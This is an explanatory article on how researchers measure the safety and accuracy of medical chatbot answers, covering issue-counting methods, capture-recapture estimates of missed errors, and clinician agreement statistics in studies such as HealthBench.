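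The evidence for this second contrast is weaker than it looks. Draelos and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the six possible pairs of chatbots but not for testing several labels. Also adjusting for all five labels would raise the p-value from 0.011 to about 0.055, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. But they used a test that didn't account for all four chatbots answering the same questions, which probably made it less sensitive. GPT-4o probably was less safe than Claude in late 2024, but this study alone doesn't establish that.

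The labels are more clearly useful for deciding what to fix. Each of the four chatbots left important information out of 18% to 22% of its answers, with no significant differences between them. Rates of problematic content varied far more, with Llama's over three times Claude's. These figures also imply that at least four in five of Claude's problematic answers lacked important information. A developer could not have learned from Claude's 4.02 alone that omissions were the first thing to work on.

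All four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine questions and acceptable answers to 80. If they had failed independently, we would expect about two and 49, so some questions seem to be harder for all of them. But one physician judged all four answers to a question, so the design can't separate hard questions from strict physicians. It does make the comparison between chatbots fair, since each physician's strictness affected all four alike.

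Labels do not always separate models better than ratings do. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* put 58 questions about a painful bladder condition to five chatbots. Each chatbot gave three to five unsafe answers, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.91), but their accuracy ratings differed clearly (p < 0.001). *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* had the same result for diabetic kidney disease. Every answer adds some information when models are compared by ratings, but only the few answers with a problem do so when they are compared by a label for a rare problem. With 58 questions instead of 222, Claude and GPT-4o would have had about three and eight unsafe answers, and the difference would not have been statistically significant.

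### Each form has its own blind spots

Studies use different labels. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to provoke bad answers and sorted them under safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. The HealthAdvice study has no label for leaks of private data, but it does have one for failing to ask about the patient, which has no obvious place among these four.

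*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, did not instruct clinicians to label false statements made up by the model. The clinicians took such statements into account when scoring accuracy and safety, but nobody can say how many there were.

Even studies that label answers "problematic" may count different things. Draelos and colleagues' physicians called 31% of the 888 answers problematic. In another study, experts sorted answers into non-problematic, somewhat problematic and highly problematic, and HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that nearly half were flawed and 19.6% highly problematic. The higher overall rate doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the researchers wrote their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers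 to medical questions half the time*, whereas the HealthAdvice questions are ordinary ones. The 19.6% may also be closer to the share that a physician with only two options would call problematic.

### Four ways to count

Suppose clinicians read N answers with a total of W words and mark M issues, and that A of the answers have at least one issue. There are four common ways to turn this into a single figure:

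- Share of answers with any issue = A / N
- Issues per answer = M / N
- Issues per 100 words = 100 × M / W
- Severity-weighted issues per answer = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / N, where n₁ is the number of issues at the first level of harm severity, w₁ is the weight for that level, and so on

Harm severity is how badly acting on the answer could hurt a patient. The weights set how many minor issues equal one severe issue.

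The choice can reverse a comparison. Take two imaginary chatbots, one terse and one wordy, that each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Terse chatbot | Wordy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 100 | 300 |
| Issues marked | 10 severe, 30 minor | 2 severe, 58 minor |
| Share of answers with any issue | 30% | 45% |
| Issues per answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Issues per 100 words | 0.40 | 0.20 |
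| Weighted, severe issue = 10 minor ones | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| Weighted, severe issue = 3 minor ones | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The terse chatbot does better on the first two measures and worse on the third. On the last measure, the ranking depends on the weight given to a severe issue, and it switches when one severe issue counts as much as 3.5 minor ones.

The share of answers with any issue is the easiest figure to understand, and the closest to a measure of clinical acceptability if raters mark only issues that matter. But it treats an answer with one issue the same as an answer with five. Counting issues per answer avoids this, but puts chatbots that write more at a disadvantage because longer answers have more room for error. Dividing by the number of words corrects for length but creates a worse problem, because a chatbot can improve its figure by adding harmless padding while the patient still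 reads the same dangerous sentence. Issues per 100 words is best kept for questions about the text itself, such as how densely errors occur in long summaries.

Weighting issues by severity, as the NOHARM benchmark does, comes closest to reflecting what patients care about. But no measurement shows whether a severe issue should count as much as three minor ones or ten, so it is safer to publish the number of issues at each severity level and let readers apply their own weights.

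*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* grades the severity of unsafe answers about painful nerve damage caused by diabetes. Of 300 answers, 28 (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Reviewers judged 10 of these minor, 12 moderate and 6 (2% of all answers) major. The 2% is a better measure than the 9.3% of how often a chatbot's answer could do serious harm.

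Counting minor issues can also make a difference between chatbots harder to detect. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* found 16 potentially unsafe answers among 150 about recurrent mouth ulcers, with no sign of a difference between the five chatbots (p = 0.57). Leaving out the five minor cases lowered p to 0.08. This is only a hint of a difference, because the result is still not significant and the researchers assigned the minor label after the fact.

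An error count also depends on how many chances there were to make the error. In December 2025, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* asked three chatbots 20 questions about rosacea, a skin disease of the face, and checked all 298 references they gave. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited references in every answer, and in some answers at least half of the references did not exist. Claude cited references in only six answers, one of which included an invented reference. Claude therefore had very few invented references per answer, mostly because it seldom cited anything. It also scored lowest on a reliability questionnaire that gives credit for citing sources.

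### The fever answer, counted several ways

The infant-fever answer shows how much the unit matters. Suppose it has 120 words in eight sentences, divided into four sections on what a fever is, fluids, medicine and when to call a doctor. It contains nothing false but has two omissions: it doesn't ask the baby's age, and it doesn't give the emergency warning for babies under three months.

| What the rater may mark | Unit | Result |
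|---|---|---|
| False statements only | Sentence, section or answer | No issues |
| False statements and omissions | Sentence | 1 of 8 sentences (12.5%) |
| False statements and omissions | Section | 1 of 4 sections (25%) |
| False statements and omissions | Answer | 1 of 1 answers (100%), with 2 issues |

The rater can attach the missing warning to the sentence about calling a doctor if the fever lasts, because it belongs there. The missing question about age has no natural place in the text, so raters who mark sentences or sections tend not to record it. Only a rater who judges the whole answer can easily record both omissions.

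With Draelos and colleagues' labels, the same answer would probably get three marks for its two omissions: unsafe, missing important information and missing history taking. It has 1.7 issues per 100 words. Adding 120 words about thermometers would halve that figure, but the advice would be no safer for the baby.

Raters also differ in how finely they divide a problem. Some would count the two omissions as one, since asking the age only serves to establish whether the warning applies. Others would add a third issue, because advice to give "fluids" does not rule out water. Draelos and colleagues' physicians repeatedly objected to answers that recommended water for infants, because it can kill them. Raters could therefore reasonably count anywhere from zero to three issues in this short answer, which makes a published count hard to interpret without the rules used to produce it.

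### How many problems does one reader miss?

The number of errors found also depends on the rater. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience looked for factual errors in the same 70 chatbot answers about drug treatment. The beginner found errors in 32 answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. With only one evaluator, the study could have reported an error rate as low as 33% or as high as 56%. The expert also found more errors in the physicians' answers, 12 compared with 4 and 5 for the other two. The expert either noticed more or was stricter, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

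In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) rechecked disputed passages on a large scale. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, has 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted to insert a factual error, wrote the other 140.

The first readers were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they knew. Each reader judged the whole answer and then each section of it, usually a paragraph or list item. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that had at least two readers, all of whom agreed that the section made a factual claim.

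These readers seldom marked an error and almost never agreed on one. They disagreed about 402 sections. They all agreed about the other 1,339, but found an error in only six of those. Counting only the unanimous verdicts would have put the error rate below one section in 200.

Cecil and Freedman then looked for errors that the readers might have missed. They had GPT-5 check each section as an AI grader, a language model that scores or labels another model's answers. It flagged 389 sections where the readers had seen no error. They added these to the 402 disputed sections, 8 that only the readers had marked, and 35 that were supposed to contain a planted error but where nobody found it, for a total of 834 sections with a possible error.

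Two groups of adjudicators, people who make the final decision on disputed cases, judged these sections. One group was 21 general practitioners, who answered from their own knowledge. The other was 156 people who had passed a fact-checking test and had to look for published evidence. Both groups saw the comments from the first readers and GPT-5.

| | General practitioners | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
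| Suspected sections judged to contain an error | 692 of 834 | 596 of 834 |
| First reader saw no error, adjudicator did | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| First reader saw an error, adjudicator did not | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Share of all confirmed errors that one first reader marked | 21% | 20% |
| Share of a first reader's marks that adjudicators confirmed | 87% | 75% |
| Two adjudicators gave the same verdict | 81% | 67% |
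| Agreement coefficient between adjudicators | 0.05 | about 0.15 |

Nearly all the disagreement came from errors that the first readers missed. The adjudicators usually confirmed the errors a first reader marked, but a typical reader marked only about one in five of the errors the adjudicators confirmed. Many of the missed errors were serious. Before seeing anyone's comments, the general practitioners called the error major in 35% of their judgements.

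The medical experts among the first readers marked only 12% of the errors that the general practitioners confirmed, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The three groups read different sections, so these rates aren't directly comparable. But the experts were also the only ones who didn't have to look anything up, and it is easy to miss a wrong figure in a familiar subject.

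The "one in five" figure probably understates how well the first readers did, because some of what they "missed" was never part of their task. Their instructions said they didn't need to verify references, whereas the general practitioners' instructions gave non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. The first readers also couldn't record missing information as a section error, yet comments about missing information influenced the adjudicators.

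The adjudication form also made a finding of error more likely. A general practitioner who first saw no error, or who wanted to do more research, had to judge the section again "assuming the comments are correct". About 65% of judgements were "error" at the first step, and another 20% became "error" at the second. Even if all the changes at the second step were mistakes, the first readers would still have missed most of the remaining errors, so they undercounted errors by an uncertain amount.

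Adjudicators confirmed errors in 692 of the 834 sections they reviewed, or 83%. This is not an error rate for chatbot answers in general, because Cecil and Freedman chose only sections where an error was already suspected. Confirmed errors appeared in about 40% of all 1,741 sections, but that figure doesn't describe ordinary chatbot answers either, since about a quarter of the answers came from a model instructed to include an error. It could also be too low, because no adjudicator reviewed the roughly 900 sections where no error was suspected.

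This selection also helps to explain the very low agreement coefficients. In the 114 cases where two general practitioners judged the same section, they both saw an error in 90 and agreed that there was none in only two. With so few sections judged free of errors, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of 81% is little evidence about their skill either way. Cecil and Freedman sensibly treat the adjudicators' judgments as another point of view and not as the truth.

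First readers' ratings of whole answers were an even weaker guide to errors, so they can't replace a search for them. Among answers with three or more sections, most of those with the highest possible average accuracy rating had a confirmed error in at least one section. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

The same thing seems to happen in other datasets. In *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the questions and annotated the chatbots' answers. Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 grader on this dataset and had general practitioners review 65 sections that the grader had flagged but the clinicians had not. The practitioners confirmed an error in 51 of them (78%). Some errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around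 a fetus), but others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. These sections too were chosen because the grader had flagged them, and the practitioners used a broader idea of error than the original clinicians had, so 78% is not the share of errors that the clinicians missed.

GPT-5 also missed errors. In another 59 sections, the original clinicians had marked an error that GPT-5 had not, and the practitioners confirmed 32 of them. An AI grader is useful here as a second check, however reliable it is alone.

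### Estimating what two readers missed

Researchers who can't afford adjudicators can still estimate how many issues their readers missed, as long as two people read the same answers separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch carry a mark, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

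Suppose reader A finds 12 issues in a set of answers, reader B finds 10, and 6 of the issues are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to find about half of what is there. If B's 10 issues are half of the total, the total is 20. In general:

estimated total = (issues A found × issues B found) / issues both found = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Reader A found 12 issues, or 60% of the estimated 20, and reader B found 10, or 50%. Six issues were on both lists, so together the readers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different issues and missed about four.

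The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the overlap were five instead of six, the total would be 24, and if it were seven, the total would be 17. The overlap can easily shift by one depending on whether two marks count as the same issue. For example, if A writes "no warning for young babies" and B writes "should have asked the age", somebody has to decide whether they match.

The formula assumes that the two readers work independently, so that B is just as likely to find an issue that A missed as one that A found. This is almost never true in practice, because some issues are easier to see than others. Both readers will probably list a dose that is a hundred times too high, but both may overlook a missing question about the baby's age.

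Suppose the answers contain 30 issues, 15 obvious and 15 subtle. Each reader has an 80% chance of finding each obvious issue and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reader finds 13.5 issues, and 9.75 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about 19 issues instead of 30, because the large overlap makes the readers look thorough even though it consists almost entirely of obvious issues.

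In the extreme case, no reader can find a certain kind of issue. Five such issues would add nothing to A's list, B's list or the overlap, so the estimate would stay at 20 while the true total rose to 25. MDHJudgments suggests that this happens. In the 35 sections that should have contained a planted error but where nobody found it, neither the human readers nor GPT-5 had marked anything, so comparing their lists would not have revealed a problem. It helps to choose readers with different backgrounds, because two pediatricians who trained at the same hospital are likely to share more blind spots than a pediatrician and a pharmacist.

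False alarms make the estimate too high. If four of B's 10 issues are not real problems, and A didn't mark them either, B has found only six real issues, all of them also on A's list. The estimate then drops from 20 to 12. Researchers should therefore check the issues that only one reader marked before using the formula. The main remaining source of error is then shared blind spots, which make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

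## How much do clinicians agree with each other, and why do they differ?

When two clinicians read the same answer and only one calls it unsafe, one of them may have missed something, or they may have different ideas of competent care. Agreement statistics measure how often clinicians disagree, but not why. Published values for medical AI answers range from below zero to above 0.9, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the rating and which statistic they chose.

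### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, includes matches that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for those:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

- pₒ is the observed agreement, as a proportion.
- pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict.

Kappa compares two raters, so with a larger panel researchers can average it over all the pairs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten physicians who marked short exam-style answers correct or incorrect. On average, a pair of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.612. For ordered scores, a weighted kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

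Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some answers. For the ten German physicians, alpha was 0.598 when they rated whether an answer was correct and 0.208 when they rated how difficult the question was. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians used a standardized form to assess hospital discharge notes written by language models, and alpha was 0.326.

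The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance. V(raters) comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) comes from everything else, such as one rater's dislike of a particular answer. Papers usually label this version ICC(2,1), where the 1 means that it describes a single rater's score.

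### High agreement on a rare problem

Suppose two clinicians check 100 answers for safety:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 94 | 2 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 95 answers. But A calls 96% of the answers safe and B calls 97% safe, so by chance alone they would both say "safe" 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 93.24%, and

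κ = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26

The low kappa here reflects a real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. Of the 100 answers, six were called unsafe by at least one clinician, and the clinicians agreed on only one of those six. A hospital that wants to catch unsafe answers should care much more about those six than about the 94 that no clinician called unsafe.

Kappa is also very unstable when a problem is rare. If B joined A in calling one more answer unsafe, kappa would jump from 0.26 to 0.48. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons checked 110 chatbot answers from May 2026 for clinical risk and agreed on 98.2% of them, but kappa was 0.491, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1. These figures are consistent with both surgeons flagging one answer and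 each flagging one more that the other passed. Three answers are too few to tell whether the surgeons are good at recognising risk.

In the extreme case, the evaluators put every answer in the same category and kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happened in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* when two evaluators rated 120 answers for recognising the diagnosis.

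The German study shows the same effect with many more wrong answers. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the larger one (0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who each marked most of them wrong would often have agreed by chance.

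Philipp and colleagues also report an adjusted coefficient, 2pₒ − 1, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. For the 100 answers above, it is 0.90. With two verdicts and two raters, it equals Randolph's kappa, which made the physicians in CQA-Eval look very consistent when hardly any answers were incorrect. No single coefficient solves this problem, so researchers should also publish the four numbers in the two-by-two table, which let readers see how many problems the agreement is based on.

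### How many raters does a reliable average need?

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual differences. If r is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, had five rheumatologists rate answers to 80 questions from patients' organisations. The answers came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's search summaries, between August and October 2025. The rheumatologists had no training in the rating form, and the ICC for one of them was 0.109. For the average of all five, the formula gives

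R = 5 × 0.109 / (1 + 4 × 0.109) = 0.545 / 1.436 = 0.38

which matches the published 0.379 apart from rounding. Solving for k shows how many such raters it would take to reach 0.80, a level that many researchers consider good:

k = R × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − R)] = 0.80 × 0.891 / (0.109 × 0.20) = 32.7

So the study would have needed about 33 rheumatologists, or between 28 and 40 given the uncertainty in the 0.109. The patients who rated the same answers were about as inconsistent, with single-rater ICCs between 0.068 and 0.204.

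Although a score for one answer is unreliable, the study is still useful for comparing systems, because each comparison draws on hundreds of ratings. The rheumatologists had a clear preference, ranking Gemini's answer first of the four 63% of the time and Google's search summary last 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A developer could reasonably use these ratings to choose a model, but not to decide whether a particular answer is fit for a patient.

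Many papers report only the reliability of the raters' average score, which is much higher than that of a single rater. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five experts and calls the ratings highly reliable. From these, we can calculate values of about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. The kidney-disease study *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* reports both kinds of ICC. For accuracy, they are 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of five. Both are correct, but the single-rater value is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each answer.

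Averaging cancels only the differences between raters. If 33 rheumatologists all overlook the same missing warning, their average will be reliable and wrong.

### From below zero to above 0.8

Two studies are near opposite ends of the published range of agreement. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, had eight emergency clinicians rate chatbot answers to 15 common questions on emergency care. Agreement (ICC) was 0.021 for completeness, 0.054 for length, −0.175 for empathy and −0.180 for clarity. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, had three clinicians rate 210 answers, with ICCs between 0.829 and 0.884. Fleiss' kappa for their yes/no verdicts on safety was 0.855.

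| Study | Clinicians | What they judged | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerhardinger and colleagues | 8 | Four qualities of three answers taken together | ICC −0.180 to 0.054 |
| Kremer and colleagues | 5 | Answers to patients' questions | ICC 0.109 |
| *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* | 9 | Discharge notes | Alpha 0.326 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 | Correctness of short answers | Alpha 0.598 |
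| Hu and colleagues | 3 | Accuracy, empathy and information quality | ICC 0.829 to 0.884 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2 | DISCERN questionnaire | ICC 0.940 |

The coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the differences are far too large for the choice of statistic to explain.

The emergency clinicians probably disagreed less than the ICCs suggest. For each question, they scored three chatbots' answers together, giving one score for completeness, one for empathy, and so on. A clinician who found one answer excellent and another poor had no rule for combining those judgments into one score. Pooling also evens out the differences between answers that an ICC depends on. The paper does not specify which ICC it used, but with eight raters and 15 questions, a single-rater ICC cannot fall below about −0.15. The values are therefore probably for the average of all eight raters, which would make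 the reliability of one clinician's score practically zero. The form failed to measure anything consistently, but this is little evidence of whether emergency clinicians can judge one answer at a time.

The hip-fracture raters had much more guidance. They were trained in every scale and given a description of each point on the accuracy and empathy scales, along with a table of what a good answer to each question should contain. Before scoring independently, they discussed the answers to the first three questions until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. They were also an orthopedic nursing expert and two senior trauma physicians, all aged 45 to 50 with more than 20 years' experience, and because they were so similar, they may agree with each other more than with other clinicians.

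Training raters is good practice if the aim is to apply a fixed rule consistently, and a high coefficient afterwards shows that they can follow that rule. A coefficient from untrained raters is more relevant to how far clinicians already share a view of what is acceptable, which matters because the standard of care depends on what the profession regards as competent. The German physicians had a reference answer for every question but no training or discussion, and reached a coefficient of about 0.6. That figure excludes the answers they declined to judge. A typical physician declined about 3% of the time on the easiest questions and 14% on the hardest.

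Clinicians also differ because some things are harder to check than others. In the kidney-disease study, the same raters used several scales, and their single-rater ICC was 0.841 for DISCERN, which includes such points as whether the text names its sources, but 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two raters scored mainly whether a model had reached the right diagnosis and the right level of urgency in 30 written cases, and their ICC was 0.972. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* similarly found that rankings of the doctors and AI systems were consistent for history taking and warning signs but inconsistent for explaining information clearly.

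The ceiling effect described earlier can also lower an ICC sharply. Suppose a rater's score typically differs from an answer's true quality by 0.7 points. If the true quality of the answers varies by a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the ICC is 1.25² / (1.25² + 0.7²) = 0.76. If it varies by only 0.25 points, the ICC falls to 0.11 with the same rating error. The rheumatologists rated nearly everything as good, with average correctness scores between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where 1 is best. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, by contrast, the models' average accuracy scores ranged from 2.64 to 4.77, and three physicians reached an ICC of 0.852.

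### Kappas that cannot exist

In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026) asked eight plastic surgeons to judge answers from GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot to 40 questions about rebuilding a breast with abdominal tissue. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.963 for accuracy and concludes that surgeons judge correctness very consistently. The same tables also list kappas of −73.428 for which answer was the most correct and easiest to understand, −22.342 for which belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for which was the least helpful or potentially problematic.

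These values are impossible because kappa cannot fall below −1. Kappa is lowest when two raters never agree, so that pₒ is 0. Chance agreement can then be at most one half, and the formula gives −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. Disagreement between surgeons therefore cannot explain a kappa of −73, although the paper interprets the negative values as weak agreement.

The impossible values in the tables may be a different statistic labelled as kappa, such as the ICC for an average, which has no lower limit. Cohen's kappa is also designed for two raters, and the paper does not explain how it was extended to eight. The 0.963 appears to come from the same calculations, so it is not evidence that the surgeons agreed. The abstract quotes this figure but none of the impossible ones, so people who read only the abstract would have no reason to doubt it.

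### How physicians voted in HealthBench

The best evidence on everyday disagreement between clinicians comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how models handle health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models generated most of the 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not do and carries positive or negative points, which an AI grader awards.

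*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the criteria for 3,474 of the conversations. Of these criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation. The other 15% were "consensus criteria", which recur across conversations and cover matters such as referring a patient to emergency care. About 30% of the criteria it used described content to avoid.

OpenAI had physicians vote on 34 of these consensus criteria to check its AI grader. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and a physician who saw both, along with the conversation, voted "met" or "not met". 186 physicians cast 60,896 votes on 29,511 cases. They answered narrow questions, such as whether a reply urged emergency care clearly enough, so their votes do not show how often they would disagree about whether a whole answer is clinically acceptable.

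*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of votes were "met", two physicians voting at random in that proportion would split on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. If we treat every case as having two votes, as nearly all did, the agreement coefficient is about 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36. That is well below the German physicians' 0.6, though HealthBench's physicians had no reference answer and were judging longer texts.

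### What the votes depend on

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the votes among three sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician voted | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the vote was about | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% measures general strictness, and means that a physician one standard deviation stricter than average voted "met" about 7 percentage points less often than an average one. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records lowered the split rate by only 0.06 points. But physicians can also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, the share due to the criterion fell by half, so individual physicians probably matter more than the 2.4% suggests.

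The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' votes on whether a reply passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% (depending on the method) of the variation in whether they agreed. Rewriting the most contentious criteria would therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

The remaining 81.8% includes differences between the replies themselves, so it can't be read as the share of medicine that is a matter of opinion. The statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the reply. Suppose two physicians both vote "met" on a good reply and "not met" on a bad one, under the same criterion. They agree completely, yet the difference between the two replies is counted under "everything else".

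In a rough calculation with votes coded as 1 and 0, the variance between two votes on the same case is half the rate of splits, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 62% of the variation comes from physicians voting differently on the same case. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60 of the 81.8 points as real disagreement. The other 22 or so points are differences between replies that the physicians saw the same way.

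### Borderline answers and missing facts

Physicians split most often on replies of middling quality. They split on 1.9% of cases when more than 94% of the votes on a reply were "met", and on 38.5% when fewer than half were. This pattern is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same votes, and a split pulls the share of "met" votes towards one half. When they left each case out of the quality measure used for it, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in splits.

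A study by Zheng and colleagues also points to borderline answers as a source of disagreement. Two groups of Chinese physicians checked the same replies against lists of yes/no criteria. Agreement was poor on 28% to 29% of the replies from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Many of the contested replies were plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to go to the emergency department or who should not take a drug, and physicians differed on whether to give credit for what was only implied.

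Missing facts about the patient matter more clearly than medical uncertainty does. A separate group process had labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
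| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds that physicians disagreed by a factor of about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is weak and that a good reply should admit it. Agreement is harder when a parent leaves out a baby's age, as in the fever example, because each physician may assume a different age.

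But some of the gap may come from the criteria. Criteria about asking for more context had the highest rate of splits of any group, at 30.0%, and they presumably apply most often to conversations where context is missing. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. Giving raters a fuller description of the patient takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but most of the disagreement would remain.

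Part of the remaining disagreement is probably because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench voted on the same case twice, so we can't tell how often they would have contradicted themselves.

Clinicians also differ when there is no AI text to interpret. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians used the same European rules to sort 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. The coefficient for agreement among them was 0.44. Individual clinicians' agreement with the reference classification ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. The rules could settle these cases, so much of the disagreement must have come from how well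 each clinician knew or applied the rules.

### What two votes can show

In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two votes. If 30% of all physicians would vote "not met" on a case, two physicians picked at random would both vote "met" 49% of the time, both vote "not met" 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. The case would therefore look unanimous 58% of the time, even though physicians disagree about it. If only 10% of physicians would vote "not met", the two would still split 18% of the time.

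When two physicians split on a case, we therefore can't tell whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them cast an unusual vote, and there is no majority to follow. Splits are also hard to explain because chance decides which two physicians vote on a case. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict splits from the length and wording of the texts and did only slightly better than guessing. They suggest the relevant features may be subtle, but even with a perfect measure of how contested a case is, predictions of whether two physicians will agree would often be wrong.

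Overall rates are much more reliable than judgments of individual answers, because they average over thousands of cases. To find out which answers physicians disagree on, researchers would need perhaps ten or more physicians to judge each answer, and some of them to judge it again weeks later.

### Specialty, region and experience

There is little evidence that a clinician's specialty changes the ratings. In HealthBench, the rate of splits ranged from 20.8% for questions in family medicine to 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, but none of the 300 pairs of fields differed significantly. Physicians also split about as often on questions in their own field as on others. However, the data do not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the questions each physician had received, a method they acknowledge is too crude to rule out a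 real effect.

Zhong and colleagues ran a very small direct test of whether a clinician's specialty affects ratings. An anesthesiologist rated 25 answers about the period around surgery and agreed with the vascular surgeons' final scores on 24 of them. Nearly every answer in the study had the top score, so this agreement is weak evidence that specialty makes no difference.

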